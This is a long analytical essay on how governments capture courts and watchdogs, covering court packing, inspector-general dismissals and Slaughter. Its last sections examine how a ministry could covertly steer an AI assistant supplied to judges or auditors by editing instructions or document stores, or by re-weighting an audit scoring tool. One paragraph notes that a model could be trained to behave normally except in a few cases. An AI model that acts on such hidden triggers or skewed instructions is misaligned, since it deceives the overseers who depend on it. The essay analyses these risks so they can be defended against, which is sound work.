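| Seats | Argentina 1990, Venezuela 2004, Hungary 2011, Poland 2015, El Salvador 2021 | A majority on the court that can strike down laws |
| Retirement | Hungary 2012, Poland 2018, El Salvador 2021 | Many vacancies at once, and a plausible reason for them |
| Appointing council | Poland 2017, Turkey 2010 and 2017 | Influence over every later appointment and promotion |
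| Discipline | Venezuela from 1999, Turkey 2016, Poland 2018 to 2022 | The removal of particular judges, and a warning to others |
| Budget and pay | Hungary 2024 to 2025 | A reason for judges to cooperate before each rise |
| Case assignment | Hungary 2012 to 2013 | A choice of court for sensitive cases |
| Court administration | Hungary from 2012, Poland from 2017 | Control of court leaders, transfers, vacancies and information |

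The methods in the upper rows require a vacancy, a new seat or a dismissal, so lawyers and journalists tend to notice them. Case assignment and administration work on judges who keep their posts, so a government can use them when it cannot replace everyone. They are also easier to use repeatedly. Hungary lowered its judges' retirement age through a statute that two courts then struck down, but one official could move a case by citing a real backlog.

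None of these governments relied only on control of court administration. In Hungary and Poland, the government took that control within about two years of a change at the constitutional court, which might otherwise have annulled the takeover. Argentina shows that a government can do without administrative control if the Supreme Court is the only court it fears.

V-Dem's index of judicial constraints fell after the takeover in all six countries. El Salvador's score collapsed in a single year. Venezuela's was already falling in 1999, before the court was enlarged, and has stayed near the bottom of the scale. Hungary's fell over a decade. Poland's started very high and fell mostly in the years after 2015. Turkey's was already falling before the coup attempt and dropped sharply in 2016. Argentina's fell less under Menem than Venezuela's did, and rose again in the 2000s. Because the index does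 not count court packing itself, these falls reflect changes in how courts ruled and governments behaved.

Hungarians had a similar impression. According to the Commission, 43% of the public rated judicial independence as good in 2022, 38% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. In the 2025 ENCJ survey, Hungarian judges rated the independence of their country's judges 7.0 out of 10, down from 2019, when they first took part. Only Ukraine and Montenegro scored lower. These scores cannot isolate the effect of the power to move cases, which lasted less than two years and coincided with Fidesz's other measures.

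### Undoing it in Poland

Argentina began undoing the enlargement of its Supreme Court 13 years later, in 2003, when a new president, Néstor Kirchner, asked Congress to impeach the judges of the "automatic majority". By late 2005, all five had resigned or been removed by the Senate. Congress returned the court to five members in 2006.

None of Poland's proposed justice reforms had taken effect by the end of 2025, according to Liberties (2026), a network of civil liberties groups. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 with a majority in parliament but without the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda refused to sign the bills on the Constitutional Tribunal in 2024, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a bill on the judicial council in February 2026 (Notes from Poland, *Negative views of Poland's justice system have grown under Tusk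 government*, 2026).

The hardest part is deciding what to do with the judges whom the altered council had nominated. The Polish government's *Main ratio legis of the draft Act* (2025), its justification for a draft law, groups them by how they got their posts. About 1,000 entry-level judges, who had no realistic way of avoiding the council, would have their status confirmed. About 1,200 judges who used the council to move to another or higher court would return to their previous posts until a properly constituted council reran the competitions. People who came from other legal professions would lose their judgeships but could apply again. The government relied on an opinion by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, that security of tenure protects only judges whose appointment complied with the constitution and European standards. Otherwise a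 government could break the rules on appointment and then use tenure to make the result permanent.

The terms of the council's old judicial members ran out in May 2026, when the 2017 rules, under which parliament elects them, were still in force. As a workaround, assemblies of judges around the country first voted on candidates, and on 15 May the lower house elected 15 members, 13 put forward by the governing parties and two by the opposition. This restored the judges' choice by political agreement, so a future majority could drop the practice without changing any law. Judge Piotr Mgłosiek (2026) argues that the new council simply continues the unlawful acts of the old one.

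Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026) reports that the council allowed 81 judges to stay on past the retirement age of 65 in its first hundred days, whereas its predecessor approved 37 such requests and refused 66 in the whole of 2025. The new council also withdrew 13 appeals against rulings that favoured judges in disciplinary cases. These decisions probably corrected some injustices, but the council still has discretion over which judges may work past 65.

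Poland's Constitutional Tribunal remains deadlocked. The government does not recognise its rulings because some of its judges hold seats that PiS filled unlawfully, and Nawrocki has refused to swear in four judges whom the new parliament elected. Both sides are using methods that PiS and Duda introduced in 2015 and 2016. In September 2026 parliament elected Maciej Berek, who had been a minister until the previous month and whom Tusk called his right-hand man. Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026) points out that the coalition's own 2024 law, which was blocked, would have barred from the tribunal anyone who had been a politician in the previous four years.

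### Undoing it in Hungary

Hungary has moved much faster because its new government has a two-thirds majority, as Orbán's did. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of 199 seats on 12 April 2026. On election night he called on the president, the heads of the main courts and other senior officials to resign. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026) supports replacing the most important of them, on the ground that the leaders of institutions meant to counterbalance Fidesz had actively helped keep it in power.

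Some institutions changed their behaviour before anyone replaced their members. In February 2026 Orbán's government issued an emergency decree ordering courts to discontinue pending cases about a levy on municipalities. The National Judicial Council challenged the decree, and on 6 May the Constitutional Court annulled the provisions that affected the courts. By then Orbán had lost the election, and Magyar took office three days later. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is also consistent with the court no longer worrying about the old government.

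The main step was the Seventeenth Amendment to the constitution, which parliament passed on 13 July. According to *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026), it ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok at once and restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, so four of them lost their seats on 1 September. It also gave the Constitutional Court back its full jurisdiction and the right to elect its own president. The presidents of the Kúria and the National Office for the Judiciary will serve six years instead of nine, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW, and judges will have a larger part in nominating them.

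On 11 August parliament elected Baka, the judge whom Fidesz had removed, as president of Hungary. András Zs. Varga has presided over Baka's old court, the Kúria, since 2021, although the National Judicial Council had voted 13 to 1 against him and he had never been an ordinary judge. On 2 December 2026 six of the council's 14 elected members asked Baka to examine whether Varga is unworthy of the office and to consider starting his removal, which would need two-thirds of parliament. *Rendkívüli teljes kúriai ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András* (Haász, 2026) reports that Varga responded by calling all the Kúria's judges to an extraordinary session in their robes. The Kúria called the six judges' view irresponsible and arbitrary, according to *A Kúria visszavágott a Varga Zs. András elnököt elmozdítani vágyó bíróknak* (Mohos, 2026).

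Court administration has changed least. In July the Commission found no progress on transparent case allocation in the lower courts. The previous government had told it that the rules needed no revision. The council wants more power to supervise the Kúria president's administrative work and the advertising of judges' posts. These changes are less dramatic than the removal of a head of state, and a government with many reforms to make may leave them until last.

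### Reform or capture?

Every government in these cases said it was correcting a problem, and some of their complaints had merit. Budapest's courts were slow, Poland's outgoing majority had filled two court seats too early, and Turkey's old judicial council was small and closed. PiS argued that judges should not choose the people who appoint judges, and noted that Spain's parliament elects the judicial members of its council. *The Rule of Law à la Carte*, published by the ECLJ, a conservative Christian advocacy group, argues that the European Commission condemned PiS but now tolerates comparable behaviour from Tusk.

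The legal form of a change to a court cannot show whether it is a correction or capture, since an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges can be either a sensible rule or a way to remove four judges. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compares the new Hungarian limit with Fidesz's lowering of the retirement age in 2011, and criticises the government for allowing only five days of public comment on the amendment. It also notes that Fidesz lifted the age limit for constitutional judges in 2013, which let five judges it favoured stay on. How the change operates is a better guide, and four features seem to separate corrections from capture fairly well.

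The most telling test is whether the change empties posts that people already hold. Parliament can set a new retirement age for future appointees without creating vacancies for itself to fill. Poland's 2017 law could have let the council's members finish their terms, but PiS would then have had to wait to replace them. Hungary's 2026 reform also fails this test, because its new age limit applied to sitting judges.

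When one party can fill vacancies alone, a neutral rule has a partisan effect. Tisza filled a vacancy on Hungary's Constitutional Court on 27 July in a hurried procedure that critics compared with Orbán's methods, according to HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026). Spain's example supports PiS's case less than it seems, because Spanish law requires a three-fifths vote in parliament for the judicial members of the judicial council, whereas the Polish law allowed a simple majority if no wider agreement emerged. Spanish judges also give their council one of the lowest ratings in the ENCJ survey.

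The stated reason for a change to the courts should also hold up under an independent check. Poland's Supreme Audit Office examined the justice minister's reorganisation of the courts and reported in October 2024 that it had not clearly made them more efficient. The Hungarian office said it was transferring cases from Budapest to reduce a backlog, but it chose which cases to move, and moving them did little to reduce the backlog. The transfers could have passed a similar check if the office had selected cases by lot or by filing date.

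A person who loses a post should be able to challenge the decision before a body that the government does not control. Baka could not do this in 2012. In a debate on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, some scholars want to apply the judgment in Baka's favour to his successor by letting an independent judicial body review any removal of the Kúria's president. Sulyok had no such review. The existing constitution provided for impeachment before the Constitutional Court, but the government avoided it, perhaps because Fidesz had chosen that court's judges.

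Hungary's new government therefore fails several of these tests, but it has also given up power, which Fidesz did not do in 2011. The Constitutional Court can again review laws on public finances, and the head of the Kúria will depend more on judges and less on parliament. Argentina's record is similarly mixed. Kirchner drove out a hostile majority, but he also signed a decree requiring him to publish his candidates' names and records and invite objections before nominating them. The smaller court also left him with fewer seats to fill.

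Turkey's 2010 reform package would have passed the tests. It removed almost nobody, gave judges elected seats on an enlarged council and won the approval of outside experts, yet six years later that council suspended 2,745 people in one morning. A reform can be fair when it is adopted and still concentrate appointments, transfers and discipline in a body that others may later control. An assessment should therefore also ask what the new body could do under a hostile majority. The same question applies to an office that reassigns cases and to a ministry server that does so automatically.

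## Which rules on appointment and removal protect independence?

Constitutions and statutes contain several safeguards to keep a government from choosing its own judges or dismissing those it dislikes. Each safeguard blocks a particular tactic, so a hostile majority can usually try another.

Shared selection gives several bodies a part in choosing judges. In Italy the president, parliament and the senior judges each choose five of the Constitutional Court's 15 members, so a party that controls parliament can directly fill at most a third of the seats. A supermajority rule applies within a single body. Each chamber of Germany's parliament elects half of the Federal Constitutional Court by a two-thirds vote, so in practice the opposition has to accept the candidates.

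Judges who serve long, non-renewable terms do not depend on the government for reappointment. Staggering those terms stops one government from filling the whole court at once. Under for-cause removal, a judge can lose the post only for a reason listed in law, such as serious misconduct, and preferably after a body outside the government's control has established the facts. A fixed court size prevents the government from adding seats for its own candidates. A judicial council takes appointments, promotions and discipline away from the ministry.

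Supermajority rules can cause deadlock, a problem the other safeguards mostly avoid, because a minority can refuse to agree to anyone. Spain's parliament could not find three-fifths for a new judicial council when the old one's term ended in December 2018, and the old members stayed until 2024. The term of Bulgaria's council has also expired, and ENCJ knows of no attempt to replace its members since the country's Constitutional Court struck down a reform in July 2024. In April 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that inspectors at a related Bulgarian body, the judicial inspectorate, could not stay in office after their terms without clear legal limits on the extension. A supermajority rule therefore needs a way out of deadlock, such as letting another body choose after a deadline.

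### Nine judges and one vacancy a year

Suppose a constitutional court has nine judges with nine-year terms, one term ends each year, and the government alone fills each vacancy. A government that lasts four years names four judges, one short of a majority. If it then passes a law adding six seats and fills them, it has chosen ten of the 15 judges.

The government needs fewer than six new seats. If it has already named *a* judges and adds *k* seats, it has chosen *a* + *k* of the court's 9 + *k* members, which is a majority whenever *k* is greater than 9 − 2*a*. It could also keep the court the same size and force out judges its opponents appointed.

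| Years in office | Judges named normally | New seats needed for a majority | Or dismissals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 9 | 10 (10 of 19) | 5 |
| 1 | 1 of 9 | 8 (9 of 17) | 4 |
| 2 | 2 of 9 | 6 (8 of 15) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 9 | 4 (7 of 13) | 2 |
| 4 | 4 of 9 | 2 (6 of 11) | 1 |

Staggered terms fail to protect a court unless its size is also entrenched, meaning that an ordinary majority cannot change it. A new government that wants a majority on the court immediately has to more than double the number of seats, which everyone will notice, but one willing to wait needs only two extra seats and can probably find a plausible reason for them, such as a backlog. In the United States and Argentina, ordinary legislation sets the number of Supreme Court judges. Germany moved its constitutional court's size and its judges' 12-year terms into the constitution in December 2024, but left the two-thirds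 rule for electing them in an ordinary statute.

Even if the court's size is entrenched, the last column of the table shows that a single early retirement after four years is enough to give a government a majority, so a fixed size also needs firm rules on removal and retirement. Staggered terms only delay a majority. A re-elected government names its fifth judge in its fifth year without changing any rule, and Viktor Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years. Longer terms extend the delay: with 12 judges on staggered 12-year terms, a majority takes seven years. A party with enough votes to amend the constitution, as Orbán's had, can undo all of these protections.

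### What comparisons between countries show

The arithmetic assumes that governments obey the rules. Researchers have studied whether written rules matter in practice by comparing legal with actual independence across many countries.

Feld and Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, surveyed experts about each country's highest court and built two scores. The legal score was based on written rules, and the practical score on what had happened, including how long judges actually served, whether governments had removed any of them early, and whether the number of judges had changed. Across 57 countries, only the practical score was associated with faster growth in income per head. Growth is not a measure of independence, but the result suggests that strong written rules are a poor guide to how a court is treated.

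*Explaining De Facto Judicial Independence* (Hayo and Voigt, 2007) tested many political, legal and cultural explanations for why courts are independent in practice, using a cross-section of countries. Independence written into law was among the more robust predictors. The rules therefore seem to matter, but a comparison at one point in time cannot show whether good rules produce independent courts or whether governments that already respect courts write good rules.

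Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, coded constitutions around the world for six separate protections: a declaration of independence, life tenure, the selection procedure, the removal procedure, limits on the grounds for removal, and protection of salaries. They measured actual independence with Linzer and Staton's index. Only the rules on selection and removal were associated with more independence in practice, and they worked in combination. As the nine-judge court suggests, a government can undo careful selection by dismissing the judges it did not choose, and secure tenure achieves little if the government chose the whole court.

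Among EU member states, however, Gutmann and Voigt (2020) found in *Judicial Independence in the EU* that the link between legal and actual independence is weak and, if anything, negative. They suggest cultural explanations, including how far people trust one another. History probably contributes too. Several newer members wrote detailed protections in the 1990s and 2000s because their courts had been weak, while some older democracies with highly trusted courts never wrote many down. A simple comparison will then make strong rules look useless or harmful even if they help.

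The studies give moderate support to combining strong selection rules with strong removal rules, and little support to any single safeguard. Because they rely on constitutional texts and expert ratings, they may miss good rules in ordinary statutes and treat rules that a government quietly ignores as sound.

### Judicial councils

International organisations have recommended judicial councils more often than almost any other reform, and many countries have adopted one. Garoupa and Ginsburg (2009), in *Guarding the Guardians*, compared countries with and without councils, and councils of different designs, and found little relationship between councils and the quality of the judiciary. They think countries keep adopting councils because they offer a compromise between judges who want autonomy and politicians who want accountability.

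In the 2025 survey, European judges' average scores for the independence of their own councils ranged from 3.4 to 9.7 out of 10. ENCJ reports very low scores for Spain and Bulgaria, the two countries where a council stayed in office past its term, and low scores for Hungary, Ukraine and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Finland, Ireland, Romania and the United Kingdom scored above 8. The organisation, whose members are mostly councils, concluded that having a council "is not enough to guarantee judicial independence" and that much depends on who appoints the members and how they behave afterwards.

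Judges may also like a council because it is generous to them, which is not quite the same as independence. But such a wide range among bodies with the same name and similar formal duties is hard to explain unless the details matter. Spain's council has drafted two proposals for choosing its judicial members, and in October 2025 the Venice Commission found that one of the proposals met European standards.

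### How the United States protected its inspectors general

American inspectors general have weaker protection than most constitutional judges. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president nominates and the Senate confirms 35 of the 70, and agency heads appoint the rest. The Inspector General Act of 1978 requires appointment without regard to political affiliation. Only two of the 70 have a fixed term, and for most of them no statute lists the grounds for removal.

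Since 2008, Congress has required the president to notify both houses in writing 30 days before removing an inspector general. In 2022, after President Donald Trump had removed several inspectors general in his first term, Congress required the notice to include a "substantive rationale" with case-specific reasons. It also required anyone the president picks as acting inspector general at one of the larger agencies to have worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days. The notice rules cover 63 of the 70 inspector general posts and give Congress a month to ask questions before a removal.

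A few inspectors general have stronger protection against removal. Where a board or commission heads the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree to the removal. The Postal Service's inspector general can be removed only for cause, and only if seven of the nine governors and three members of its regulatory commission agree. Congress has required more than a letter in these cases, but not for the inspectors general of the large departments.

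### The dismissals of January 2025

On Friday 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, 17 inspectors general received identical two-sentence emails dismissing them immediately "due to changing priorities". *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reproduces the text. Congress received no notice. Trump told reporters that he did not know the inspectors general and that such dismissals were standard. Barack Obama and Joe Biden had each removed one inspector general.

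The agencies carried out the dismissals by cutting off the inspectors general's access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Trump for the missing notice and reasons, and CBS News reported eight months later that they had received no reply. On 11 February Trump also dismissed Paul Martin, inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, a day after Martin's office warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze were weakening controls over $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid. Pasternak counted 21 dismissals by March 2026.

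Eight of the dismissed officials sued on 12 February 2025. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she did not reinstate them. She reasoned that if she did, the president could send Congress a proper letter and remove them again 30 days later, so losing those 30 days was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies an order. Government Executive (2025) reported that she called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

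Reyes's reasoning is sound on its own terms, and it shows the weakness of a notice rule. A president who breaks a 30-day rule deprives an inspector general of at most 30 days in the post, so a court has little to restore. The rule does make a dismissal more politically damaging, but only if Congress holds the president to account. Reyes put off the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case about the president's removal power. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to prepare their requests for a final judgment.

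### Who replaced them

*From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, an investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, describes several of the successors. Trump chose Cheryl Mason, a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs, as inspector general of the secretary's department. She ended the office's early public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's staff complained, and told NOTUS the alerts were burdensome and had little effect. She also cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors from a report because, she says, they were outside its scope. Mason says she alone makes the final decisions.

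Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, is the new inspector general at the Labor Department. According to two people familiar with the matter, he dismissed the official leading an inquiry into the labor secretary, a former colleague in Congress. He later told a campaign audience to vote for every Republican they could find. Brian Harrison, the acting inspector general for housing, told staff that Congress meant inspectors general to be "the strong right arm of the secretary".

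Much of this account comes from unnamed employees, and the White House calls its nominees highly qualified. Offices in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 financial year than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, but they also had nearly 20% fewer staff. The drop in audits is about what a smaller workforce would produce under any leadership. Investigative reports fell further, which fits the employees' accounts better. Neither figure measures what offices left out of the reports they published.

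### The president's removal power after *Slaughter*

The Supreme Court decided the related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. It held that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and overruled a 1935 precedent (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the institution's distinct history.

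The Court did not settle whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from removal. These officers hold significant authority but work under a superior whom the president can remove. This open question is the main uncertainty for inspectors general. Reyes had called the constitutional question "a close call" in 2025, because inspectors general fit neither the category of inferior officers nor that of principal officers. The president appoints the most important of them directly, which counts against protection. In favor of protection, they mostly examine the government's own conduct, whereas the Court's clearest examples of executive power were actions against private parties. But they can issue subpoenas, and some of their staff can make arrests.

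Lower courts have so far limited the effect of *Slaughter*. In *Comans*, the first ruling on the question, Judge Michael Nachmanoff upheld the protection of the former chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency. He relied on *Perkins*, an 1886 Supreme Court decision that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers when it lets department heads appoint them. On 26 October 2026, in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) considered whether the same civil service protections could constitutionally cover a federal prosecutor. He ruled that her dismissal was unlawful and ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay. *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ’s Workforce* (Lorrain, 2026) reports that the department has appealed. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports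 that in December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge go ahead with a similar case. Immigration judges are Justice Department employees and do not have the life tenure of federal judges.

If *Perkins* survives, Congress may find it easier to protect inspectors general appointed by agency heads, such as that of a small commission, than those appointed by the president, such as the Defense Department's, because *Perkins* most clearly covers officials whom agency heads appoint. But a former general counsel of the Government Accountability Office argued that an inspector general is more independent the further the appointing authority is from the audited agency, which favours appointment by the president.

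*The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) proposes fixed terms, removal only for cause and protected budgets. Lang is New York State's inspector general. The paper came out in May, a month before *Slaughter*, and the limit on removal is now doubtful for federal officials whom the president appoints. But states and cities have more than 170 similar offices, and the ruling does not prevent them from adopting all three protections, because it concerns the president's powers.

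Any removal rule also depends on who enforces it. Federal employees normally appeal dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now remove at will. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the board's two remaining members have disclaimed power over the removal of anyone an agency can describe as an inferior officer. The Postal Service's inspector general is also vulnerable, though less directly. Seven governors must agree to the inspector general's removal, but if a president can dismiss governors at will, that rule offers protection only until the president has replaced enough of them.

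The administration has also stripped job protection from the lawyers who draft the board's decisions. They shape rulings they do not sign, and rules that cover only the board's members would not protect the lawyers.

### Could such rules protect the people who run the AI?

The staff who administer an AI system for a court or an audit office are in a similar position. One may decide which rulings go into the document store, and another may hold the password for changing the system's standing instructions. When a ministry supplies the system, these staff usually work for the ministry or its contractor, and the ministry can reassign them without a judge hearing why.

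AI administrators would be easier to protect in law than inspectors general. Baker and colleagues distinguish officials with significant legal authority from those who administer internal systems or give technical advice, and they regard the second group as closer to ordinary employees. Nachmanoff's reasoning would protect both groups. Other countries could protect AI administrators through their normal civil service law. A statute might let the court appoint its AI administrators and forbid the ministry from transferring or dismissing them without the court's consent.

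Tenure alone would do less for an administrator than it does for a judge. Nobody may instruct a judge how to rule, but a civil servant normally has to carry out lawful instructions, and an order to remove old judgments from a document store may look lawful. Tenure helps her refuse such an order only if the law also says that the court alone can give it. It would not help if a second person at the ministry had the same password. Contractors are even harder to protect, since the ministry can end the contract without dismissing anyone, and no statute gives tenure to the engineers at the company that built the model. Tenure can also keep the wrong person in place, as happened in Poland with judges appointed through its altered council, so the rules on selection have to come first here too.

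Protecting the judges but not the administrators defeats part of the purpose of staggered terms. In the nine-judge court, those terms ensure that the judges owe their posts to different governments. If all nine use the same research assistant, a change to its document store reaches all of them on the same day, including the five whom the current government did not choose. The change will have less effect on judges who rely less on the assistant.

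The older safeguards also make interference visible to someone who can complain. The eight inspectors general sued within three weeks because each had lost a job and had an email to prove it. A judge whose AI assistant had stopped returning certain rulings would have no comparable evidence to show a court.

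## What can a government change in an AI system it supplies?

A government that supplies an AI system can change what a judge or an auditor sees by choosing the vendor and model, editing the standing instructions or the document store, adjusting thresholds, issuing updates, setting users' permissions, or deciding whether to renew the contract. Most such changes are ordinary maintenance, so occasional interference is hard to spot.

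### From the purchase to the off switch

The choice of vendor and model affects everything the system writes, because developers train their models to follow different principles. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, describes how the American developer Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The company has also disabled some tasks outright, such as making biological weapons. Two vendors' models could summarise the same benefits appeal differently, for instance by expressing different amounts of doubt about an official's account. If the government switched vendors, judges would see that the tool had changed, but few could say how the old one would have summarised the same appeal.

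Gentile, in *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence*, argues that if the executive had influence over a court's data centres, training data or algorithms, people could reasonably doubt the court's independence under European Union law. She concludes that neither the government nor parliament should provide a court's AI. By that standard, an AI research assistant that a ministry supplies to a court could give people reason to doubt the court's independence, even if the ministry never misuses it.

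The vendor writes some of an AI system's standing instructions, a reseller may add others, and the agency that buys the system can usually add its own. For example, a ministry could tell the judges' AI research assistant to present official guidance first wherever the case law is unsettled. Each summary would still be accurate. A judge would have to compare many summaries, or put the same questions to another tool, to notice that the ministry's interpretation always came first.

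If someone removes a ruling from the assistant's document store, the opposing lawyer in a contested hearing may cite it and expose the gap. But many people who appeal against a benefits decision have no lawyer, and an auditor searching old files for irregularities has no opposing party to point out missing documents. Asking the assistant to list its sources helps only a little, because the list includes only documents it found.

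Staff notice if a new threshold doubles their workload, but they are much less likely to notice a change in the mix of cases if the number stays the same.

Vendors initiate most updates, but the ministry often decides when to install them and whether to tell users. After an update, the same question may get a different answer without anyone intending it. Users may sense that the tool has become terser or more cautious, but they cannot easily show it unless they saved earlier answers.

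A government can change permissions, mostly without affecting the system's answers. A judge will notice if she loses access, but not if an administrator gains the right to read her searches. A government can also shut the system off or let the contract lapse. Everyone notices when this happens, but the threat may matter more than the act, for example if an audit office is finishing a critical report while the finance ministry decides whether to renew its software.

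Most of these changes leave a trace in some ordinary record, though often not one that the oversight institution holds.

| Point of control | Ordinary record of a change | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and model | Tender documents and contract | The ministry's purchasing office |
| Standing instructions | Dated versions of the text | Whoever runs the system |
| Document store | List of contents, with dates of additions and deletions | Whoever runs the system |
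| Thresholds | History of settings, and the list of cases that staff reviewed | Whoever runs the system, and the institution itself |
| Updates | The vendor's notices and release notes | The vendor and the official who manages the contract |
| Permissions | List of users and administrators, and its changes | The system's administrator |
| Renewal and shut-off | Contract dates, budget lines, cancellation letter | The ministry, and sometimes the institution |

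These records would not reveal tampering inside the model. Someone with access to the training process could teach a model to behave normally in most situations and differently in a few, and a buyer who tests it with ordinary questions may not notice. This takes more skill than editing a document store, so a ministry that already controls the store has little reason to try it.

### Five hundred contracts out of 10,000

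Suppose a national audit office uses a scoring tool that the finance ministry supplies. Each year the tool ranks 10,000 government contracts from most to least suspicious, and the auditors have time to review the top 500. Ten ministries have 1,000 contracts each, and in a normal year each has about 50 in the top 500.

The tool adds points for warning signs, such as a single bidder, a late price increase, or an urgent procedure that skips competition. Over the summer the finance ministry's contractor cuts the points for the urgent procedure, saying they caused too many false alarms. Ministry A uses that procedure far more than other ministries do. Forty of its contracts drop out of the top 500, and the next 40 in the ranking, all from other ministries, take their place.

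| | Ministry A | The other nine ministries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed before the change | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Reviewed after the change | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Review rate before | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Review rate after | 1% | 5.4% | 5% |

The auditors still review 5% of contracts overall. They review four or five more at each of the other ministries, which is too few to attract attention. If one reviewed contract in five has a serious fault, the auditors' findings against ministry A fall from ten to two, and their annual report makes the ministry appear to have improved.

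Auditors who track the review rate for each ministry will see the change at once, because ministry A's rate has fallen by four-fifths while the others' have risen slightly. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since 500 contracts drawn at random would include between 37 and 63 from ministry A in about 19 years out of 20. The drop may still have an innocent reason. The urgent procedure may really have caused false alarms, or ministry A may have stopped using it. But the auditors now know which ministry to ask about and can demand the history of the scoring rules.

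The auditors can calculate each ministry's review rate without the supplier's help, because they know which contracts they reviewed and can count each ministry's contracts from the public accounts. But this method works only for groups that somebody counts. If the new scoring had moved attention from one contractor to another within ministry A, the ministry's rate would have stayed at 5%. The audit office should therefore also count by contractor, region and type of purchase, and should not let the finance ministry choose the groups.

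### American rules on how models behave

The United States government has written several of these controls into its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees spending and purchasing for the president, issued instructions for carrying it out that December. Those instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), require agencies to put two principles into every new contract for a large language model. The model must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

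The principles are reasonable as written, but it matters who decides whether a model meets them. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's central purchasing, published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have let the government test a system at any time against its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret, and suspend the system until the vendor fixed any problem. The contractor would also have had to carry out, as far as possible, any directive on AI that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued during the contract. OMB, an office under the president, could thus have changed a model's behaviour in the middle of a contract for every body using it.

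GSA published a revised draft of the clause in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that it dropped both the government's licence to use a system for any lawful purpose and a ban on systems refusing requests because of the vendor's policies. The neutrality rule became stricter, as contractors would have to ensure neutrality instead of only making commercial efforts towards it. The revised draft also named the places where bias can enter: training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), retrieved documents, system prompts and other settings. After adopting some of the public comments, GSA issued the clause for immediate use ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It took effect on 19 October, according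 to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

The June list includes most of the points at which a ministry could influence a judge's AI assistant, but it places the duty on the contractor. The March draft put no comparable duty on an agency that writes its own standing instructions or fills its own document store. It also classed instructions, uploaded documents, users' questions and logs as government data, which gives good protection against vendors, who may not train their models on the data and must log any access by their staff. But the draft did not distinguish between the department that signs a contract and the watchdog that uses the system, so it does not protect an inspector general from the host department.

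The OMB memorandum does not bind the courts, because its definition of an agency covers only executive bodies. It also leaves out the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor and the American supreme audit institution. The memorandum cites only the executive-branch part of the statutory definition, and the GAO appears in the other part. Inspectors general are in a weaker position because their offices belong to the agencies they audit. The memorandum does not mention them, but it covers any language model a department buys, whatever the use, so it presumably covers a model the department shares with its inspector general.

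The GSA clause may extend further, to courts and the GAO, because the March draft defined the government as any body entitled to buy through GSA, and federal law lets both do so on request. A court that bought a model this way would get one that the executive could test with benchmarks the judges had never seen. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal the benchmarks only when it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor.

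While the benchmarks stay secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much such rules change the answers a judge or an auditor gets. The most likely effect is caution, because a vendor that faces an undisclosed test, and the costs of a terminated contract if it fails, has reason to make its model bland on any subject that might count as ideological. The March draft gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of a dogma, and the June draft removed that example. An inspector general auditing the enforcement of civil rights law would need a model that deals with that subject frankly.

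### The exclusion of Anthropic

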